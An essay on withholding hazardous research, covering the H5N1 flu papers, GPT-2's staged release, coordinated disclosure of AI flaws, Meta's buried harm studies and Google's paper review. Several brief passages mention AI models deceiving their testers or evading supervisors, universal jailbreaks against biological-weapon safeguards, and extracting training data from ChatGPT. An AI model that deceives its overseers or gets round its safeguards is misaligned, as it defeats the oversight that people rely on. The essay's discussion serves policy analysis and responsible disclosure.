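Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flu pandemic would kill ten million people and that publishing the details raises the chance of a deliberate one by 1 in 10,000. Publication then causes 1,000 deaths on average. Suppose that it also raises the chance of stopping a natural pandemic of the same size by 1 in 50,000, which saves 200 lives on average. If withholding works perfectly, it is clearly the better choice. But if attackers would get the details anyway nine times out of ten, withholding prevents only 100 deaths, while health officials without the details lose the chance to prevent 200. Even a very large possible death toll does not settle whether to withhold, because secrecy could also lead to a pandemic.

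### Would the details have helped an attacker?

In December the whole board thought the papers could help an attacker. By the end of March a majority had concluded that neither would be immediately useful to one, because the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus was both, though they had read the same revised manuscript, heard the same presentations and attended the same classified briefing as the majority.

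So the board's experts disagreed about a fact, and secrecy made it harder for anyone else to help settle it. Ehrlich recalls that people who had not read the manuscripts made ill-founded assumptions about them, which the board could not correct without breaking confidentiality. More generally, when a hazardous finding is withheld, outside scientists can't check whether it is as dangerous as the reviewers believe, so an overestimate or underestimate of the danger can last longer than it would if the paper were published.

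### Could defenders have managed without them?

The experts in Geneva thought the full results would help health authorities recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses early, and might help develop vaccines. Most of the board came to agree, partly because of new evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in nature.

The dissenters doubted that anyone could use the information soon. They argued that the existing surveillance system could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread, and that viruses in the wild might evolve differently from those in the laboratory. Looking for the published changes could even distract from more important ones. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that, without major new resources, the data would not fundamentally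 change how affected countries monitored and controlled the virus.

The majority also had a diplomatic reason to publish. Health authorities rely on countries where H5N1 circulates to share virus samples. Those countries might become less willing to cooperate if the United States appeared to be keeping useful results from them. Secrecy would carry this risk even if the dissenters were right about surveillance.

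### Could anyone have contained them?

The weakest premise was that redaction would work. The participants in Geneva read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and agreed that redaction was not viable. Some pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Nobody had a system for deciding who should receive the details, delivering them to laboratories around the world and keeping them confidential. The group thought such a system might be useful in future but could not be built in time.

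In its official findings, the board emphasised the new scientific information, but one member, the molecular geneticist Ken Berns, told Holtcamp more bluntly that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job. Both the majority and the minority of the board still wanted a controlled way to share sensitive findings.

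The reversal is therefore weak evidence that withholding is wrong in principle. It shows that a redaction plan is unlikely to work if people have to figure out how to carry it out after the manuscripts are finished. In the same week, the United States issued a policy that tried to avoid this problem by reviewing federally funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins from the proposal stage. Such reviews need not burden science much. In one survey that Holtcamp describes, an initial screening flagged 2.9% of 3,444 annual progress reports to NIH as having potential for misuse.

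### Who should decide?

Even if all three premises hold, whoever judges that they do may have an interest in the answer. Osterholm made this accusation against NIH in a leaked letter about the March meeting, writing that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research themselves, and so had a stake in the board's advice. He also said that he was not suggesting a sinister motive. This account is from *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes.

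NIH rejected the charge. Amy Patterson, its associate director for science policy, replied that her office had sent members the draft agenda a week before the meeting and had found no comments from Osterholm, nor any suggestions from him of other experts to invite. He had also presented some of the supposedly missing arguments himself, she said, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). The letters don't show whether a different agenda would have changed any votes. But NIH had paid for both studies and was running the meeting that would decide whether they were published. Ehrlich, who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, thinks any agency in this position has a conflict of interest, because it wants to promote research it considered important enough to fund.

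If NIH's interest had any influence, it favoured publication, whereas an AI company deciding whether to release evidence against its own product has an interest in secrecy. A stake in the result makes a decision-maker unreliable in either case, but a cautious rule such as "when in doubt, withhold" would only help against a bias toward publication, the kind Osterholm alleged.

The Dutch government also intervened, deciding that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to a foreign journal. Officials saw this as the only tool they had, according to van der Bruggen (2015) in *Gain-of-Function Debate*. Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence. He could have faced up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence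 in April 2012.

Erasmus went to court over whether the government could require a licence for a scientific paper. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but in 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling, holding that Erasmus had no case to bring because it had already received its licence. The question was therefore still unsettled after more than two years of litigation.

Holtcamp's article also illustrates the problem with leaving the decision to scientists and editors. Only 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that answered a survey had a written policy on papers whose findings could be misused. The researchers and editors who published work on a more lethal mousepox virus had no access to the classified information about the spread of smallpox that they would have needed to judge the risk. People with that access generally work for governments, which have their own interests.

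### Three safeguards

One safeguard is to let an independent body decide. Ehrlich proposed a presidential commission with its own staff and budget, access to security information and the power to set its own agenda. The agency that funded a study would have only a limited part in discussing it. She left open whether the commission could overrule a funding agency and how anyone would enforce its decisions. A commission that could only advise would resemble the board it replaced, although an agency with a stake in the outcome would find it harder to influence.

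Another option is to release the details only to vetted readers. The government could not arrange this for the flu papers in 2012, but *Science* and a team including Microsoft researchers did so in 2025 for a study showing that AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins could get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, scientists who want the withheld data or code must state their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert committee reviews each request, and the material is divided into tiers by hazard. The committee works through a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, so the authors do not choose who may check their work. This arrangement can't stop a capable outsider from repeating the research independently.

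The remaining safeguard is an expiry date on the decision to withhold. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, has described several versions for AI research. A researcher might announce when the full work will appear, or promise to reconsider on a fixed date. Either commitment keeps withheld work from being forgotten. Automatic release suits a software fault that engineers can repair in the meantime, but it suits a virus less well, because publishing the details may be just as dangerous after a year. For such findings, someone other than the person who made the first decision should review it when the date arrives.

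### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI applied the argument for secrecy to GPT-2, an AI language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published a paper describing the model but released only a small version, less than a tenth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

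By then others had shown that the delay could do little to keep such a model from the public. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own full-sized copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. The lack of known misuse doesn't show whether the delay worked or was unnecessary. The delay at least hindered research fairly little, since other scientists could read the paper and OpenAI shared the full model with a few research groups before its public release.

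OpenAI's later secrecy had no such end date. In 2020 it offered customers access to GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an online service but did not release the model itself. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI omitted the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. The Partnership on AI warns that a company may adopt a restrictive policy in the name of responsibility when its real aim is to protect intellectual property, and mixed motives like OpenAI's can hide this abuse.

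The organisation also warns that while a careful developer works on safeguards, a competitor may launch a similar system without any. A company that delays alone therefore bears the full commercial loss from waiting and may not prevent the harm, which is one reason some researchers want governments to set the rules for everyone.

### Government review of AI research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes the most far-reaching version of such rules. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI an extinction risk. His workshop paper assumes that countries have agreed to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, and lists 28 possible ways to check that nobody is continuing the research. Under one of these, pre-publication review, organisations and researchers doing work close to what the agreement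 prohibits would submit their results to the authorities. The authorities, perhaps with the help of automated classifiers, would check that the results did not come from prohibited research.

American law already gives the government similar powers. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, no matter who produces it, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of patent applications that affect national security.

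Containing AI research would be harder than containing weapon designs. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and difficult to secure. He also cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. Someone with modest resources might rediscover such an idea after a reviewer had blocked it. But slowing the spread of ideas could still slow progress, even if the proposal doesn't contain them all, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and the large experiments are easier to detect.

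The review would target research that makes AI more capable, not evidence that AI is dangerous, but one paper can contain both. For example, a study of how a model learned to evade its supervisors might reveal a training method that also made the model more capable. A government could then block the paper for a legitimate reason and suppress an embarrassing finding along with it. Scher acknowledges that his methods could be misused for "suppression of legitimate research", surveillance and political repression, and that well-meaning officials could apply them badly. He does not define which research would be off limits, and he treats the design of the reviewing body as mainly a political question. The bird flu dispute suggests that these choices would largely determine whether people could trust the review. A reviewer could reduce the risk of suppression by publishing the conclusion of every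 blocked safety study, as the NSABB originally recommended for the flu papers.

### Reporting flaws privately, with a deadline

Computer security uses a more limited form of secrecy, called coordinated disclosure, that meets most of the objections to secrecy. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the organisation that can fix it, then publishes after a set time, often 90 days. The people who need the details get them immediately, and the details need to stay secret for only a few months. A company that ignores the report can't keep the flaw quiet indefinitely.

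Researchers have used this method on AI. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found they could make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including people's personal details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published their paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 90 days later.

Unlike that flaw, many AI hazards have no obvious owner. The Partnership on AI gives the example of a technique for making realistic fake videos. It exploits the limits of human perception, which no company can fix. Warning experts in detecting fakes requires first working out which self-described experts are genuine, and the search may itself reveal that the technique exists.

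A flaw in one product may affect several companies, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system for reporting such flaws. Researchers would use a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes covering a wide range of flaws, including harmful behaviour that is not a conventional security problem. Shared infrastructure would send each report to every company and public body that needed it, so the researcher would not have to identify and contact them all.

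They also wanted developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test products in good faith and follow the rules. Some of the same researchers had argued for this, and for protection against losing an account, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Without these protections, a company could use a researcher's report of a flaw as evidence that the test broke its terms of service. But one company's promise can't bind another company or a public prosecutor.

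Companies have since adopted parts of this. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered selected researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of their safeguards against helping to make biological weapons, meaning a single technique that reliably defeats them. The programmes gave some outsiders permission to attempt what the companies' terms normally prohibit, and a reason to report what they found. But they covered only a narrow class of flaws, and the companies chose who could take part. OpenAI also required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings, so they had no date after which they were free to publish.

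## Meta's internal research on harm to young users

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has employed social scientists for more than a decade to study how its products affect people. Leaks and lawsuits have made their unpublished work the best-documented case of its kind at a large technology company. They studied the harms of a social platform, such as anxiety, poor body image and sexual approaches to children, so their findings reveal little about AI models. But AI developers, like Meta, hold the evidence against their own products.

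### The studies Frances Haugen leaked

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents that included research on teenagers. The company had asked girls how Instagram affected problems they already had. Of those who felt bad about their appearance, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse, according to Infobae's *Zuckerberg (Meta) sopesó dejar de investigar daños sociales en sus plataformas* (2026). The research recorded what the girls believed, so it could not establish that Instagram was the cause.

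Meta replied that the press had picked out the worst result. That September, its head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, wrote that the girls had answered questions about twelve problems, including loneliness and anxiety. On eleven of them, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The exception was body image. That is a fair point about the research, but the public had seen none of these results before the leak.

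The research Meta did publish was mostly favourable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues list papers by its researchers which found that Facebook helps people after a bereavement, benefits well-being and increases voter turnout. They accept that each finding may well be true. Someone who read only the journals would still have got a one-sided picture, as doctors did from the published trials of antidepressants.

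### The virtual reality research

In 2025 four current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about children's safety on the company's apps and virtual reality (VR) headsets. Staff had worried as early as 2017 that children were lying about their ages to use VR products designed for older users. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the four alleged that Meta had deleted and edited evidence of harm that its researchers had gathered. They also said that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using the headsets, to avoid trouble with regulators.

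In its report on the disclosures, The Washington Post described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenage boy told Meta's researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Jason Sattizahn, one of the researchers, said their boss then ordered them to delete the recording and the written notes.

Meta answered that any such deletions would have protected the privacy of minors. Privacy law restricts what a company may keep about young children without a parent's consent, but researchers could have deleted the recording and kept an anonymous note of what the boy had said. One interview can't show how common such approaches are. To find out, Meta would have needed systematic data on children in virtual reality, which its lawyers had allegedly advised researchers not to gather.

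### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta began an experiment called Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen to measure how people felt after deactivating Facebook. An experiment can separate a product's effect from everything else in a user's life, which surveys and interviews can't do. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted by Carrier Management (2025).

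The project became public in November 2025 through a court filing by American school districts, which were suing Meta and other platforms. The districts allege that Meta published nothing and called off further work because it disliked the result. Meta's official internal explanation was that the "existing media narrative" had influenced participants. But one researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another employee compared keeping quiet about it to the conduct of the tobacco industry, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health Impact*. These quotations come from the plaintiffs' lawyers, who would naturally choose the most damaging ones.

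Meta's spokesman Andy Stone answered that the study was a pilot. LegalReader quotes him as saying that its staged design was supposed to overcome expectation effects, and that the project ended because the pilot showed it did not. Expectation effects are a real problem in this kind of study. People who quit Facebook know they have quit, unlike patients in a drug trial, who don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Those who have read that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to.

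Later evidence suggests that the effect exists but is small. In an experiment run with Meta before the 2020 American election, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues compared people who left Facebook for six weeks with people who left for only one. The longer break improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, less than a third of a conventionally small effect. The experiment had the same weakness as Mercury, since participants knew whether they had quit, but the researchers still published it as a working paper in 2025.

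The school districts also allege that Meta lied to Congress by saying, despite the Mercury results, that it could not quantify whether its products were harmful to teenage girls (Information for Practice's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*). This allegation is harder to judge than the decision to stop the study, because the findings quoted in the press concern Facebook users in general, and a company could truthfully say that they did not measure harm to teenage girls. But an answer that left out the experiment would have given Congress a poor idea of what Meta knew.

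### How lawyers and courts can hide research or bring it out

Involving lawyers can make research harder for outsiders to obtain. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Copying a lawyer into an email does not make a routine survey privileged, but a company has a much better case for withholding a study that a lawyer commissioned to advise it on legal risks.

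Attorney-client privilege does not apply when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., applied this exception to messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about teenagers. Meta called the conversations routine and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

Research without such protection is open to discovery, the stage before a trial when each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. The plaintiffs can ask for all research on a subject, so they don't need to know that a particular study exists. This makes discovery more powerful than a leak, which depends on an employee who has access to the documents and is willing to take them.

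Discovery gives documents to the opposing lawyers, but not necessarily to the public. In cases like these, judges usually issue a protective order, which lets a company mark documents as confidential and bars the other side from using them outside the lawsuit. If a court filing quotes those documents, the quotations may be blacked out in the public version until a judge or the parties lift the restriction. Reporters learned about Project Mercury from unredacted filings.

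A settlement can stop the process at any point. If the parties settle before trial, the unreleased documents generally stay under the protective order, which may require the plaintiffs to return or destroy them. The parties can also agree to keep the terms secret. A settlement may well be the best outcome for an injured teenager, since it brings money without years of appeals, but the public loses a trial in which executives would have had to explain the documents.

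### The trials of 2026

Two juries ruled against Meta within two days in March 2026. The first, in Santa Fe, heard New Mexico's claim that the company had misled users about its platforms' safety for young people. Some of the evidence came from outside researchers, including a centre affiliated with New York University, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence From CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026).

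The jurors also watched recorded testimony from executives. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was asked about image filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery and said that none of the "anecdotal examples" people had given him was clear evidence of harm. A company can always make that argument if it has avoided collecting better evidence. The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties. After a second phase of the trial, a judge added $567 million for a teenage mental health fund and ordered the company to protect young users in the state (*Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026); the $25 billion in that title is from a separate privacy case).

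A day after the Santa Fe verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube. It awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used both since childhood and held Meta responsible for 70%, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Half the award was punitive, because the jury found malice, oppression or fraud. The jury saw internal documents, one of which included the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens" (Free Press Journal, *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026).

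Snap and TikTok had settled with the same woman before the trial, on undisclosed terms. Meta's lawyers emphasised her difficult home life, and the company said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Meta appealed in July. Within days of the two verdicts, Stephen Carter, a law professor, had written in *Social Media's Courtroom Losses May Not Last* (2026) that he doubted they would survive on appeal.

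The largest case, brought by 29 states in 2023, reached trial in federal court in Oakland that August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, testified that internal research had found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company disclosed. The states also questioned Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about his public promotion of the "Take a Break" feature. An internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*.

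Meta settled in the second week of a trial expected to last about six weeks. It denied the allegations but agreed to pay the states up to about $18 billion, of which $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026, *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B*). The settlement still needed a judge's approval, and New Mexico and Florida did not join it.

In October Meta also settled with both plaintiffs in the next Los Angeles trial, one of them after jury selection had begun, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the first school district chosen for trial had settled with all the companies. The districts' allegations about Project Mercury were therefore never tested at trial in that case.

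### A reason not to investigate

If a company's internal studies of harm become evidence against it, it has a reason to stop doing them. Zuckerberg raised a version of this problem in an email to senior colleagues in September 2021, the day after the first reports based on Haugen's documents. He wrote that Apple did not seem to study such harms (9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*). Apple treated what people did on its platform as their own responsibility, and he thought this approach had worked surprisingly well. He wrote that Meta drew more criticism because it measured its problems, and that its figures gave the impression that those problems were worse there than elsewhere.

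His colleagues defended the research. David Ginsberg and Javier Olivan, both vice presidents, argued that it guided product improvements, though Olivan also wanted to find a way to end the leaks. Guy Rosen, who was in charge of platform safety, suggested centralising the sensitive work (Exame's *Inspirada pela Apple, Meta avaliou ocultar pesquisas sobre segurança infantil, indicam e-mails* (2026)). Meta continued the research but put it under closer central control. New Mexico's lawsuit made the exchange public in February 2026, and a spokesperson then said that Meta remained committed to transparent research.

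The verdicts have added a legal cost to the bad publicity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study costs $1 million and has a 40% chance of finding harm. Catching the harm early would save the company $10 million, but the documents would add $50 million to the damages it can expect to pay. In millions of dollars, the study is then worth

0.4 × (10 − 50) − 1 = −17

to the company. It does better by not looking, even if users would have gained far more than $17 million from the discovery.

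This calculation underestimates the risk of ignorance. Courts can hold a manufacturer responsible for dangers it should have discovered. The state cases also depended largely on the difference between what Meta knew and what it told the public, which a company can eliminate by publishing its research as well as by abandoning it. Ignorance does reduce the risk of punitive damages, because a jury will find malice or fraud much more easily if the company had a study in its files.

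Some evidence suggests that companies do investigate less. The most direct example is the lawyers' alleged advice about children in virtual reality. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified at both March trials, said that internal researchers had once worked with relative freedom but no longer seemed to, according to TechDefused. He no longer works there, so this is an outsider's impression.

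A company can also continue its research while making an unwelcome result less likely. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that court documents that emerged in October 2026 contain Meta's explicit plans to do this through study design. Cailin O'Connor is a philosopher of science and one of Bak-Coleman's co-authors. Press coverage of the documents focused on a plan to discredit Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who warns that social media makes children anxious.

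Her paper with Bak-Coleman gives an example of how much such choices matter. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A 2010 paper from Meta on the benefits of Facebook for well-being used a looser threshold of 10%. In the 2020 election experiment, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, and chance alone would produce an effect at least that large 1.5% of the time. Because the researchers were testing many outcomes at once, they applied a correction that raised this probability to 7.6%, so they reported no significant effect. The result would have been significant under the 2010 threshold. The same result can therefore count as an effect or not, depending on a rule the researchers choose. This doesn't prove a deliberate double standard, because the correction is good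 practice and the papers are more than a decade apart.

### Required studies and access for outsiders

Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a law that would make companies release internal research after a set period. They acknowledge that it might discourage companies from doing the research at all. In the example above, the law would increase the $50 million. A milder rule would make companies disclose which experiments they have run, without the results. Outsiders could then see that a result exists and is missing, as they can with a trial register. In the same paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues call for journals to require approval from an independent ethics board before publishing a company's experiments on people.

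None of these rules makes a company study something it would rather not know about. A government would have to require the study, as the FDA does when it demands trials before approving a drug. It would also have to specify what to measure, because harms such as depression may build up over years of use, and an experiment that takes people off a platform for a few weeks could easily miss them. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a partial step, since it requires the largest platforms to assess their risks to minors every year.

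The alternative is to let outside researchers study the company's data. Meta has done this voluntarily, most ambitiously for the 2020 election studies. It says in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it had no authority to restrict its academic partners' findings. However, every experimental design needed Meta's approval. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the work rigorous and trustworthy but told Tech Policy Press that it was "independence by permission" and not a model for future collaborations.

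Meta also changed the conditions being studied by introducing 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms during the study period. The reviewers and editors of the resulting papers did not know this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the effect to fitting filters on a factory only while someone measures its pollution, though there are good reasons to suppress harmful content around an election.

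A later project gives four laboratories data about teenage users but forbids them to ask which content those teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers have already found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw in their feeds, compared with 3.3% for others. The outside scientists cannot check this result or study how such material affects the people who see it.

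Access that a company cannot withdraw would avoid these problems. The Digital Services Act lays the groundwork for it, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues think it is not yet clear how well the act will work. They suggest keeping sensitive data in secure facilities, like those for census records, with an independent board deciding who gets access. The states' settlement is narrower. It gives an independent auditor "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to communicate with the attorneys general, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). It also forbids Meta to make misleading statements about its safety features. A company can comply with that ban by saying less, so the auditor's access matters more for revealing unwelcome findings.

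### What carries over to AI developers

The legal pressure on Meta applies most directly to chatbot companies. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, which makes AI companions, face consumer safety and wrongful death lawsuits that rely on the same argument about defective design, according to Futurism's *Bells Tolling*. Plaintiffs in such cases can use discovery to demand chat logs and internal studies. The companies therefore have the same reason as Meta to avoid studying, for instance, whether long conversations with a chatbot leave lonely users worse off.

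Discovery is much less useful for the dangers that frontier developers test for before release, because a lawsuit normally needs someone who has suffered harm. If a model deceives its testers in a laboratory, nobody outside has been injured, so no plaintiff can ask a court for the results. Developers do publish some of these tests in system cards, whereas Meta did not routinely publish its research on teenagers.

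Lawsuits are also slow. The public learned about Project Mercury five years after Meta ran it. If findings about an AI model took that long to come out, the developer would have already replaced the model several times.

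## Review of staff papers before publication at Google and OpenAI

Meta's social scientists wrote mostly for their colleagues, whereas AI companies have long attracted researchers partly by letting them publish, though the researchers still need permission. Google staff send a paper to internal review before submitting it to a journal or conference. The reviewers check for problems such as leaked trade secrets, and can approve the paper, ask for changes or refuse. Most companies with a research laboratory have a similar process, which is hard to object to in principle, since a careless paper can give away an invention or expose customers' personal data.

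Review becomes suppression when a company blocks or softens a sound finding to avoid embarrassment. Most of what outsiders know about Google's review process comes from a dispute that became public in December 2020.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had written a paper on large language models with the linguist Emily Bender and a doctoral student at the University of Washington. Four other Google scientists were also co-authors, according to Fortune (2020). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that developers were building ever larger models without first considering the drawbacks. Training them takes a great deal of energy. The training text comes largely from the internet, so it contains racist and sexist language that the models can reproduce, and there is too much text for anyone to check. The title refers to the argument that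 a model strings words together according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. Readers may still trust the output because it is fluent. The paper recommended weighing the drawbacks before building a model and spending more on carefully chosen, documented data.

Google already used such a model in its search engine. In November 2020, after the authors had submitted the paper to a conference, managers asked Gebru to withdraw it or take the Google employees' names off it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, rather than the standard two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback (Columbia Journalism Review summarises the email). Reviewers then turned the paper down. Dean said it fell short of Google's standard because the authors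 had overlooked many earlier studies, for instance on making models more efficient and less biased.

Gebru and members of her team rejected this explanation. MIT Technology Review (2020), which saw a draft, reported that the paper did mention efforts to shrink the models and measure their bias, but argued that these efforts had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held this paper to a standard it did not usually apply. The objections could still have been correct, but authors can normally add missing references. In an email to colleagues, which appears in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Gebru complained that a manager read her the feedback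 from a confidential document and that she was not supposed to know who had contributed to it, conditions that make criticism hard to answer.

The two sides also disagree about how she left. Gebru says that Google fired her. She had told managers that she would not retract the paper without further discussion, and that she would resign after an appropriate time if there was none. According to Data Center Dynamics, the company replied that it could not meet her demands, accepted her resignation immediately and cut off her access to its systems. VentureBeat quotes Dean as saying, "We accept and respect her decision to resign." In both accounts, she threatened to leave and Google chose the date. Besides the paper, Google objected to her email to colleagues, in which she had criticised the company's treatment of women and minorities and told them to stop working on its diversity programmes.

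The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency peer-reviewed the paper and published it in March 2021. The paper lists four authors, one of them as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru. Google had dismissed Mitchell the month before, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. According to the acknowledgements, the paper was the work of seven people, some of whom had to remove their names at their employer's request.

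The conference accepted the paper, which makes it hard to argue that the work was unfit to publish, although a company may reasonably set a higher standard for work that carries its name. But peer review could act as a check only because some of the authors did not work for Google and were free to go ahead. If all seven had been employees, the paper would probably not have been published.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

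Later that December, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that Google had added a second layer of review. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain subjects, such as face analysis or software that sorts people by race, gender or politics. Three employees told the reporters, Dave and Dastin, that the policy had begun in June. According to an internal page, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

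Another edition of the article, Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), lists further subjects, including China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Some of these are sensitive for any large company, but the last two meant that staff had to get advice from the public relations team before studying faults in Google's own products and services.

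Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. In one, a senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, the kind of software that chooses videos on YouTube. The manager added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft, as quoted by Hasnain in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, had warned that the technology could promote disinformation and discriminatory results and lead to "political polarization". The published version instead said that such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and it no longer credited any Google researchers. Reuters could not find out why.

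The review was milder in another case. Google scientists and outside colleagues had shown that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material. Their work was a forerunner of the 2023 attack on ChatGPT. After a long exchange with reviewers, they removed a discussion of how this might break copyright or European privacy law, and Google let them publish the rest. A company has an obvious reason to keep its staff from speculating in print about its legal liability. Other scientists still learned that the flaw existed and how to test for it, but a regulator would have had to work out the legal consequences independently. The changes to the recommendation paper did more harm because they affected what readers would take its finding to be.

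### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and rivals such as OpenAI built their products on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had since introduced stricter vetting of papers (according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer papers now (Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025)).

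Waiting six months to publish a new training method is ordinary trade secrecy. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the newspaper's sources also said DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. One former researcher said the comparisons covered safety as well as ability. If DeepMind stopped a paper because it showed that Gemini, Google's main model, was less safe than a competitor's, that would be a clear case of suppression.

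The paper about OpenAI's weaknesses doesn't fit that explanation, because publishing it would have embarrassed a rival. The reported concern was that it would look like retaliation. Whatever the motive, blocking the paper would have left ChatGPT users uninformed about the weaknesses. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said it routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. No outsider has seen the drafts, so the public can't tell which account is right.

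### OpenAI's economic research

Governments need evidence about job losses from AI as well as about models that deceive their testers. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about releasing its economists' negative findings, such as those on jobs AI might replace (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*). Tom Cunningham, one of at least two people who had left the economic research team, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, 2025). He now works on measuring AI capabilities at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

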